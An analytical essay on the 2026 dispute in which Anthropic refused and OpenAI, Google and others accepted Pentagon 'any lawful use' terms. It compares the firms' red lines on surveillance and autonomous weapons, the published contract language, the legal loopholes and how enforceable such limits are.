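# When competing AI firms claim the same red lines but accept different contracts

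## The 2026 dispute and the question it raises

Companies that build large AI models sell them to governments and the public, and most restrict how customers may use them. Some uses are red lines, which a firm says it will not allow for any customer. In early 2026 two American firms, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), both said they would not let the US military use their systems for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) wanted both firms to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which would let the government use a system for any legal purpose. Anthropic refused and lost its military business. OpenAI signed within hours and said it held the same red lines. Customers, employees and legislators then had to work out whether the two firms' promises meant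 the same thing.

### From the 2025 contracts to the agreements of May 2026

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic was already the most established of the four in defense work. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public's. Those terms permitted offensive cyber operations, for instance, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in force.

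The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then made the Pentagon's position general policy. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memo of 9 January, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His instruction, which named no company, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

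xAI accepted the standard. On 23 February a defense official confirmed, in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), that the firm had signed an agreement for its Grok model. Until then Claude had been the only model available on the systems that handle the military's most sensitive work, so the Pentagon now had a possible substitute, though officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

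The next day Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree to all lawful uses by then, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from contractors' work on those systems. He warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a security risk while the other treated Claude as essential to security.

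That same evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and would see whether it could reach its own deal, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

On 27 February President Trump did not wait for the deadline. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) puts his post at 3:47 p.m. Eastern time. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X. The formal letters came afterwards: Hegseth's are dated 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. (The courts have since disagreed about these measures. The California court held them unlawful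 in August, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in a parallel case in September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.)

OpenAI reached its agreement on the same day, according to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published on 28 February. The page included some of the contract's clauses, among them one that permits use "for all lawful purposes". In it, OpenAI argued that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. On 2 March OpenAI announced added language on domestic surveillance, which also covers commercially acquired personal data, such as phone locations that agencies buy from brokers. Altman later conceded that the first version had been hasty and had made the company look "opportunistic and sloppy", according to *U.S. Dept. of War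 Dismisses Anthropic, Embraces OpenAI*.

Google followed at the end of April. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* relayed a report in The Information that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose", a phrase that comes from one anonymous source. The news came on Tuesday 28 April, a day after more than 560 Google employees published a letter asking their chief executive to refuse such a deal. The date is inferred from Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), which was published on Friday 1 May and places the report "earlier this week".

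On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes all eight as covering "lawful operational use". Some of the firms were still finalizing details, according to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

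### How the firms word their red lines

Anthropic and OpenAI have stated their red lines several times, in slightly different words.

| Statement | Surveillance | Weapons | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 26 February | "Mass domestic surveillance" | "Fully autonomous weapons" | No red line |
| Altman's staff memo of 26 February, in Axios | "mass surveillance" | "autonomous lethal weapons" | Humans "should remain in the loop" when the stakes are high |
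| OpenAI, 28 February | No use for "mass domestic surveillance" | No use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" | No use for "high-stakes automated decisions", such as "social credit" |

OpenAI describes this as the same two red lines as Anthropic's, plus a third. On its face, OpenAI's list is longer, and its line on weapons may also be broader because it omits the word "fully". Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy.

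Anthropic and OpenAI drew similar red lines but gave different reasons for them. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models are not reliable enough to power them. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. Anthropic could therefore relax its line on weapons as models improve without breaking its word. Altman wrote in a memo that OpenAI would ask for a contract covering every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons as examples. On this account, the limits come from the law and from where the model runs.

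OpenAI could consistently state a red line and sign an any-lawful-use clause if the law, or another term of the contract, already forbade everything the red line rules out. OpenAI took roughly this position on surveillance, writing that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. Amodei thought the law had a large gap. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life. So both firms ruled out "mass domestic surveillance" but disagreed about how much of it is legal, or possibly about what the phrase covers.

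Pentagon officials told Axios that they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or swiftly deploying autonomous weapons. They objected to a private company dictating how the government may use AI for national security. If everyone meant what they said in February, no one involved wanted the forbidden uses, and the dispute was over who sets the limits and how firmly.

### Three senses of "the same"

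People who say two firms have made the same commitment may mean that the firms used the same words, that their commitments forbid the same uses, or that the firms would behave the same way under pressure.

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, sell search software to one city's police force, and both promise "no mass surveillance of residents". Alder's contract defines surveillance to include searches of phone-location records bought from brokers. Birch's contract doesn't define the term, and the police force's lawyers take it to cover only data that officers gather themselves. An officer may therefore use Birch's software, but not Alder's, to search bought records for every phone that was near a protest.

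Suppose Birch now copies Alder's definition into its own contract, so that both commitments forbid the same uses. A year later, a new police chief tells both firms to delete the definition or lose the work. The police force accounts for 2% of Alder's revenue and 60% of Birch's. Alder gives up the work, and Birch deletes the definition. Someone who compared the two contracts the day before the chief's demand would have found no difference.

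Different words can also forbid the same uses, so a difference in phrasing proves little by itself. An outsider wants to know whether two commitments are equivalent, meaning that they forbid the same uses and that the firms would uphold them under the same pressure. Identical wording doesn't guarantee this.

OpenAI's conduct shows that a company's public red lines can stay almost the same while the wording of its contract changes. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the company restated its three red lines on 8 July 2026. The wording was almost identical to that of 28 February, although in March the contract had gained an express limit on the use of bought personal data. OpenAI presented the March language as making its principles clearer, and the limit may have been implied all along.

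Conduct under pressure is even harder to compare, because it concerns what a firm would do if the demand came. Anthropic refused an ultimatum that carried two threats. OpenAI signed a contract it had negotiated while the government was directing those threats at Anthropic. Because the firms faced different pressures, their decisions do not establish how either would have acted in the other's place.

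### What outsiders cannot see

In this dispute, an outsider is anyone who must judge a commitment without seeing the full contract or its use, including members of Congress. In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the contracts allow lawful operational use on classified systems (Warren, 2026). She asked whether the terms were identical for all eight suppliers, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it did not offer Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were still those of 28 February. Anyone comparing the two firms' commitments would need those answers first.

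Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, has since obtained more than 400 pages of documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes many of the pages as heavily redacted. They include one contract on OpenAI's classified deployment. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other firms.

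Even when a contract is released, it can be unclear whether that version was ever in force. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one of the released contract versions sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version was the signed one, but hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it. OpenAI may well be right, but an outsider could not tell from the document.

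Even the full contracts would not show how the Pentagon uses the models, because that use is classified and sometimes the supplier cannot see it either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically, read the Pentagon's prompts or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, but outsiders cannot check that verification.

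The negotiations were private too, and more has emerged about Anthropic's than about OpenAI's. Because Anthropic sued, the court record includes the emails that Amodei exchanged between 4 December and 4 March with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks. They show that the two sides were still negotiating after 27 February, the date of the final break in the public story. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." The Intercept's lawsuit produced contract paperwork but no such correspondence, so outsiders rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of its bargaining and on what unnamed sources told reporters.

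## What each contract forbids

One way to compare two red lines is to check whether they forbid the same uses. A contract restricts the customer beyond the law only if it forbids some lawful use. If a contract has an any-lawful-use clause and no other term rules out any lawful use, the customer has promised only to obey the law.

### Which texts are public

No complete, unredacted contract text is public for any of the four firms the Pentagon hired. The fullest records, which Biddle obtained by lawsuit and described in September 2026, cover the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments to them. All four agreements contain the same language about refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told Biddle that the documents cast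 some doubt on the firms' supposed limits. The doubt is reasonable, but "autonomous systems" covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets. The federal court in California also found that Anthropic's two prohibitions applied throughout, so the phrase doesn't show that Anthropic had given them up.

The records are thinner for classified networks, where the dispute arose. On 6 February 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a document in which OpenAI agreed to a contract version numbered P00003. The copy of P00003 that the government released contains the "minimal refusal rates" language, and Biddle reports that both sides now call it a draft. An amendment dated 27 February covers OpenAI's classified deployment and provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section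 and all the text under the heading where the disputed language appeared in P00003. Biddle's articles mention no document containing the surveillance language that OpenAI announced in March.

The public evidence on permitted uses consists of excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish, accounts of Anthropic's negotiations, and an anonymous report about Google. Almost nothing is public about the uses xAI permits.

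### Anthropic's 2025 terms and the revision it rejected

According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post from early March 2026, Anthropic wrote its red lines into the 2025 contract. They prohibited domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Fortune (2026) describes the weapons Anthropic wanted to exclude as those able to decide on a strike without direct human oversight. These are paraphrases, and the contract's wording remains private. "Domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, according to the blog post, so the scope of that ban depends on a definition that outsiders haven't seen. They can't tell whether a search of ten thousand people's records would count as "mass", or whether an officer who approves forty targets in a minute would count as a human in the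 kill chain.

The Pentagon's private drafts seem to have been more complicated than its public demand for "all lawful use". Emil Michael wanted a clause committing the department to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" was a loophole. *A Tale of Three Contracts* gives the example that the Pentagon might decide an override was inappropriate because an enemy could exploit it, and the clause would then require nothing.

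According to the same account, by the last days of the talks the Pentagon was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate", and the two sides had probably found acceptable wording on weapons. They still disagreed about surveillance. Anthropic now offered to allow work on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the 1978 law that governs spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States. In return, it wanted to be excused from analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on that analysis.

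Some of this comes from unnamed private sources. The post's author openly sides with Anthropic and warns that those sources could be mistaken or lying. But the account fits Amodei's public complaint about bought data and Michael's email of 4 March, which said that the two sides were very close. If it is right, roughly one item was still in dispute by the end, the bulk analysis of data about Americans that the government may lawfully hold.

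### What the law allows, and OpenAI's surveillance clauses

The most detailed public account of that law is *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its anonymous writers say that none of them works for a major AI lab or the Pentagon, and an unnamed expert in national security law checked their reading of OpenAI's contract. The post describes two large gaps between what the law forbids and what most people would call mass surveillance.

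The government may not set out to gather Americans' communications in bulk, but one gap lets it keep those it picks up while looking for something else. An agency that taps an undersea cable to find al-Qaeda messages may also sweep up those of millions of Americans. It may store them all and later run targeted searches, for example for a suspected spy. Officials reserve the word "collecting" for the search and call the earlier step "gathering", which is how a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans.

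The other gap, which Amodei had pointed out, is commercially acquired data. An agency can analyze data it has bought more or less as it pleases. The main exception is certain phone-location records, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018. That case concerned records investigators obtained from phone companies, and it did not settle whether buying similar records from a broker is different. Fortune (2026) calls the legality of such large-scale analysis murky. Until recently, agencies had too few people to read every message in a large database. An AI model can do so, and *All Lawful Use* gives the example of a model that assigns each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

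The contract text that OpenAI published on 28 February forbids very little. It permits use "for all lawful purposes" on three conditions: the use must comply with the law, fit the military's operational needs and follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The first condition repeats the permission, and the second means whatever the Pentagon needs. On the third, *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that no such protocols exist yet and that the military could probably set its own.

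A separate sentence covers intelligence work. It requires the Pentagon to handle private information under rules that already bound it: the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), two statutes including FISA, Executive Order 12333 (the main presidential order on intelligence), and the Pentagon's own directives requiring a foreign intelligence purpose.

The next sentence looks more like a red line, but its wording weakens it. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" and then adds the odd phrase "as consistent with these authorities". Monitoring that follows any rule at all is arguably constrained, and the added phrase seems to exempt whatever the laws just listed allow. It is also unclear whether records that anyone can buy count as "private". The contract similarly bars domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act (the law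 limiting the military's role in policing) and other laws permit it.

It is hard to name a lawful act of surveillance that this text forbids. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Howard and Versweyveld, reached the same view. He said that beyond obeying the law, the Pentagon had only to follow department policy, which it can change. OpenAI says the Pentagon already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, but this may settle little even if true. *All Lawful Use* reports that officials use the term only for searching their databases en masse. If so, they can sincerely call mass surveillance illegal without counting the analysis of bought records as part of it.

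### The March amendment

The language OpenAI announced on 2 March, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also printed, has two sentences. Under the first, consistent with applicable laws such as FISA, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

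This is the first published OpenAI clause that appears to forbid something lawful. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called it an improvement, provided the Pentagon applies it in good faith. Carson then played the part of an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for ways around it, in comments that *A Tale of Three Contracts* reproduces:

- "Surveillance" is a legal term. FISA defines it, roughly, as using a device to acquire the contents of communications. The amendment cites FISA, so the lawyer would argue that analyzing location records from a broker isn't surveillance at all.
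- "Tracking" and "monitoring" have no such definition, but both suggest following somebody over time. A single question, such as who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March, might be neither.
- "The Department understands" is weaker than "this limitation prohibits", and the lawyer would claim that the difference is deliberate.

The argument from FISA looks like the weakest of these. The second sentence expressly mentions bought data, and those words would have no effect if analyzing such data could never be surveillance, tracking or monitoring. Courts generally avoid readings that make a phrase meaningless. The argument about single questions is more worrying, because one question can cover a whole city.

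The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another loophole. An agency that collects Americans' messages while pursuing a foreign target can say it did not intend to monitor those Americans. Searching the messages later for one of them by name is plainly deliberate in ordinary English, but FISA permits some such searches, and the ban applies "consistent with" FISA.

Both firms' red lines concern *mass* surveillance, but the amendment leaves out that word. On its plain reading, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's model to deliberately track even one American, which a ban on mass surveillance would not cover. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement, but OpenAI published no clause containing this promise.

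### The weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's contract text on weapons is narrower than its red line. The clause bars the Pentagon from having the model "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause does not prohibit that use.

Congress has passed laws on armed force in general, but according to *All Lawful Use*, only Pentagon policy deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, suggest and rank possible targets.

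The directive's central rule is that both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test the weapons realistically, have lawyers review them and train the people who use them. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before the military fields them.

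This leaves a lot of room. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. It also does not ban any type of weapon, although Lawfare, a national security law publication, says the belief that it does is widespread even inside the Pentagon.

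The US government has said that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon and situation. A commander might exercise the required judgment when deciding where and when to send an autonomous weapon, without anyone approving individual strikes. The directive must allow something like this, since it sets out how to approve weapons that by definition strike without further human input. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the clause in OpenAI's contract forbids almost nothing, because it applies only where human *control* is required, and the policy usually requires only human *judgment*, which is compatible with full autonomy.

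OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, has the same structure. The only decisions the contract bars the model from taking over are those "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". This clause would not bar an automated loyalty score unless a law or policy already required a person to approve it.

OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told Biddle in September that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, and he listed them without any of these conditions. The published sentences don't support unconditional red lines, though the redacted sections may contain more.

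OpenAI had a further argument, which concerns where the model runs. The contract covers cloud deployment only, and OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself (edge deployment). *All Lawful Use* replies that an AI in a data center can steer a drone over a radio link, as human pilots already do. The reply seems right as far as it goes. A link can be slow, and an enemy can jam it, so cloud steering would suit some missions badly, but that is an engineering problem and the contract does not forbid anyone to solve it. (OpenAI also relies on its safety stack, meaning the technical controls around the model, which is a matter of who can stop a use.)

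### Whether the contract freezes today's law

Much of OpenAI's text refers to law and policy, so it matters which version applies. OpenAI claimed that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that the Pentagon must therefore keep to current standards even if the government later loosens them. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, wrote on X that OpenAI had meant the law at the time of signing. In terms of the sets above, L would keep its February 2026 contents.

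Howard and Versweyveld reply that L changes when the law does. They argue that American courts take "lawful" to mean lawful when the parties perform the contract, and they cite a long line of Supreme Court cases. In one, a railroad gave a couple free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings institutions had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Court took this to include statutes that Congress passed later. A contract can instead fix the law at a certain date with a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has not published one, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government.

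The cases prove less than this suggests. In the railroad case, a later law forbade what the contract required, whereas the fear about OpenAI's contract is that a later law or policy will permit what the contract was supposed to forbid. The Pentagon would break no law by keeping a promise to refrain from a lawful use, and Anthropic's 2025 terms contained such promises. In *Winstar*, the government had promised the institutions favorable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished. Congress remained free to change the law, but the government was liable for breaking its promise. So the government can agree to limits that outlast a change in the rules, and the question is whether it did so here.

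Howard and Versweyveld have the stronger argument on that narrower question. The only dated policy in the published text is Directive 3000.09, "dtd 25 January 2023", and the date appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The surveillance statutes carry the years 1947 and 1978, but those years are part of their names, and Congress has amended both many times. OpenAI's intent would matter more if the Pentagon had said it intended the same. *A Tale of Three Contracts* is slightly more generous. It says a case can be made that the dated reference preserves the 2023 directive, but describes the directive as a weak barrier anyway.

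Within months, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. If OpenAI is right, its contract preserves the 2023 standards whatever an update contains, but if its critics are right, each update can change what the contract permits without OpenAI's agreement.

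A contract that follows the law as it changes can also become stricter. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) shows that some legislators wanted rules of their own, and if Congress required a human to approve each strike, such a contract would require it too. A contract that freezes the law would only preserve a directive that doesn't require such approval.

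### Google and xAI

Besides "any lawful government purpose", The Information's source reported one other phrase from Google's terms. In it, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" uses of the kind that the red lines cover. "Not intended for" describes a product's purpose and does not forbid other uses. "Should not" is stronger, but in contracts it usually expresses advice. Lawyers who want to create a duty write "shall not" or "will not", as OpenAI's did. A court might still find a duty if the rest of the contract supported one. On these words alone, Google appears to discourage some lawful uses without forbidding them.

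The only published wording on xAI's permitted uses is the all-lawful-use standard and the similar phrase in the May announcement. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the other seven suppliers had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. That is possible, since OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but the announcement doesn't establish it. The March language on surveillance may appear only in OpenAI's contract.

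### Four test uses

The table shows how each arrangement treats four specific uses. It is based only on the terms on permitted uses, not on whether anyone could detect or stop a breach. "Probably" marks an inference from the negotiations, unsettled law or wording that lawyers dispute.

| Use | Anthropic, 2025 terms | Revision Anthropic rejected | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, as amended | Google, as reported | xAI |
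|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing bought location data on Americans in bulk | Probably forbidden | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Probably forbidden | Unclear | Probably permitted |
| Searching incidentally collected messages for one named American | Unclear | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Unclear | Unclear | Probably permitted |
| A cloud model selects targets and an officer approves each strike | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Probably permitted | Probably permitted |
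| A drone chooses and attacks targets with no human approval | Forbidden | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably permitted |

**Bought location data.** Anthropic's 2025 terms are private, but their entry is "probably forbidden" because the Pentagon pressed Anthropic for permission to analyze bulk data on Americans, which it would hardly have needed if the terms already gave it. OpenAI's February text adds no limits on bought data beyond existing law. The amendment mentions such data by name, and its entry would be a plain "forbidden" if not for the arguments about single questions and the Pentagon's "understanding". Anthropic's old terms and OpenAI's amended ones may well match on this use, which mattered most in the final talks.

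**Incidentally collected messages.** Searching these messages for one suspect is hardly mass surveillance, so Anthropic's 2025 terms might have allowed it. But Anthropic first made its offer on FISA material in February, which suggests it had refused such work before. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's amended text forbids the search, because the search is deliberate but FISA may permit it. Excluding the NSA would rule out an obvious user, but perhaps not every military intelligence unit.

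The firms hardly differ on target selection with human approval, and neither firm's red line rules it out. Amodei supports partially autonomous weapons, and Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification". OpenAI's clause covers only a model that directs weapons "independently", and the Pentagon's directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software proposes the targets and an operator selects them.

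The California court found that Anthropic's 2025 terms forbade using its model to operate a drone that acts alone. Whether the revised terms forbid this depends on final wording that nobody has published. OpenAI's cloud-only term rules out running its model aboard the drone. If the model steers the drone from a data center, whether the contract forbids it depends on whether any policy requires human control of that weapon. The amendment didn't change this because it concerns only surveillance. Under xAI's contract, operating a drone that has passed the Pentagon's reviews appears to be a lawful use like any other.

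Only Anthropic's weapons limit rests on the unreliability of present models, so only that limit's entry in the last row could consistently change as models improve. More capable models are a greater threat to the "fundamental liberties" that Amodei, in Fortune, wanted to protect from mass surveillance. *All Lawful Use* gives a different reason for limiting autonomous weapons, which is that human soldiers can refuse an order to fire on protesters and a robotic force that always obeys would remove that safeguard. A firm that drew its line for that reason would have no reason to move it as models improved.

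## Who interprets the contract and who can stop a use

Identical clauses can protect people to different degrees because no contract covers every case, which economists describe by calling contracts incomplete. Nobody drafting in February 2026 could list all the requests officers might make of a model a year later. In papers from 1986 and 1990, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore argued that when a contract leaves a decision about an asset open, the asset's owner has the power to make it. They called this power residual control.

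Suppose Alder and Birch, the two search-software firms, now have the same contract with the police, including the same definition of surveillance. The police then buy data the drafters never considered, radio signals from tire-pressure sensors, which can identify each car that passes a roadside receiver. Alder runs its software on its own servers and has to connect each new data source, so in practice Alder decides whether the ban covers tire signals. Birch delivered a copy that runs at police headquarters, so the police decide, and Birch may never learn what they decided.

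Even a clause that clearly covers a use can fail if nobody can show that the use took place. Economists distinguish a breach that the other side can observe from a verifiable one, which that side can prove to a third party such as a court. Say a forbidden search is worth $1 million to the police, and a proven breach would cost them $5 million. If Birch has a 50% chance of noticing the search and then a 20% chance of proving it, the expected cost is $500,000, so police who care only about money will run the search. Clearer wording might make the breach easier to prove, but it wouldn't help Birch notice the search.

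### One disputed search

OpenAI's amended contract leaves room for argument about single searches of purchased data. If an analyst at a military command asks the model which phones in that data were near a certain street in Tulsa one afternoon, the Pentagon decides at that moment whether this is the "surveillance" that the contract forbids. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment" (Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*). If the Pentagon's lawyers think the search is lawful, or if nobody asks them, the analyst goes ahead.

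Tillipman contrasts Anthropic, which reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, with OpenAI, whose contract defines its limits through laws and department policies that the Pentagon interprets. An explicit ban would help a supplier in a later dispute, because a judge would read the ban's own words and have less reason to defer to Pentagon policy. But it would have made no difference on the day of the search. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the scores and that the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic would therefore have struggled to observe a breach of its terms, let alone prove one.

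One proposal might have given Anthropic a say at the time of use. According to Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Michael presented this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The court described it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operational decisions. Both descriptions are partly right. Exceptions would loosen the ban, but if Anthropic had to grant them by telephone, it would decide the hardest cases, possibly during an operation.

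Suppose OpenAI learns of the Tulsa search and objects. Under an ordinary federal contract, which follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the government's main rulebook for buying), a contractor must usually keep performing while it pursues a dispute under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman points out that a decision would come months or years after the search and that the remedy is usually money.

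Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of breach. They normally compensate the party that suffered the breach, and OpenAI would have lost very little, since the Pentagon had paid for its service. The people whose phones are on the analyst's list are not parties to the contract. They may have Fourth Amendment rights, but those don't depend on what OpenAI signed.

Secrecy could also prevent a court from deciding a dispute. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a case about a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted relief to neither side because judges could not examine a central defense without exposing military secrets. Even if OpenAI had complete logs of the Tulsa search, it might be unable to use them in court.

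### Other transactions and the threat to leave

The Pentagon's AI agreements may not follow the ordinary rules. Tillipman describes Anthropic's July 2025 deal as a prototype "other transaction" agreement. *Other Transactions*, a guide from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, defines other transactions as legally binding instruments other than standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. They give the military a flexible way to work with companies that don't usually sell to it.

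OpenAI did not say what kind of agreement it signed in February, and Tillipman argues that nobody can assess whether the red lines are enforceable without knowing this. Records that Biddle has since obtained describe the 27 February document as an amendment, so it probably modified OpenAI's own 2025 prototype agreement, which would make it an other transaction too.

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transactions, so any procedure for disputes has to come from the agreement. Slides by the law firm Perkins Coie (2019) list some of the laws that do apply: fiscal law, criminal law and the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that cheat the government. These laws mainly protect the government against its suppliers and offer little to a supplier if the government breaks a promise.

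Tillipman treats this freedom as a weakness, and it is one for a supplier that bargained badly or in a hurry. But a supplier with enough leverage could use it to negotiate a right to suspend service during a dispute, which FAR contractors usually don't have. OpenAI negotiated over a few days, so a carefully built disputes procedure seems unlikely. It can't be ruled out, though, because the government blacked out the amendment's section on system oversight.

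When a developer supplies the military through another company, Tillipman notes, the developer's own agreement with the government may not settle how the military uses the model. Claude, for example, also runs inside the Maven Smart System, a military platform built by the defense contractor Palantir. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic's most direct claim over a forbidden use might have been against one of those partners.

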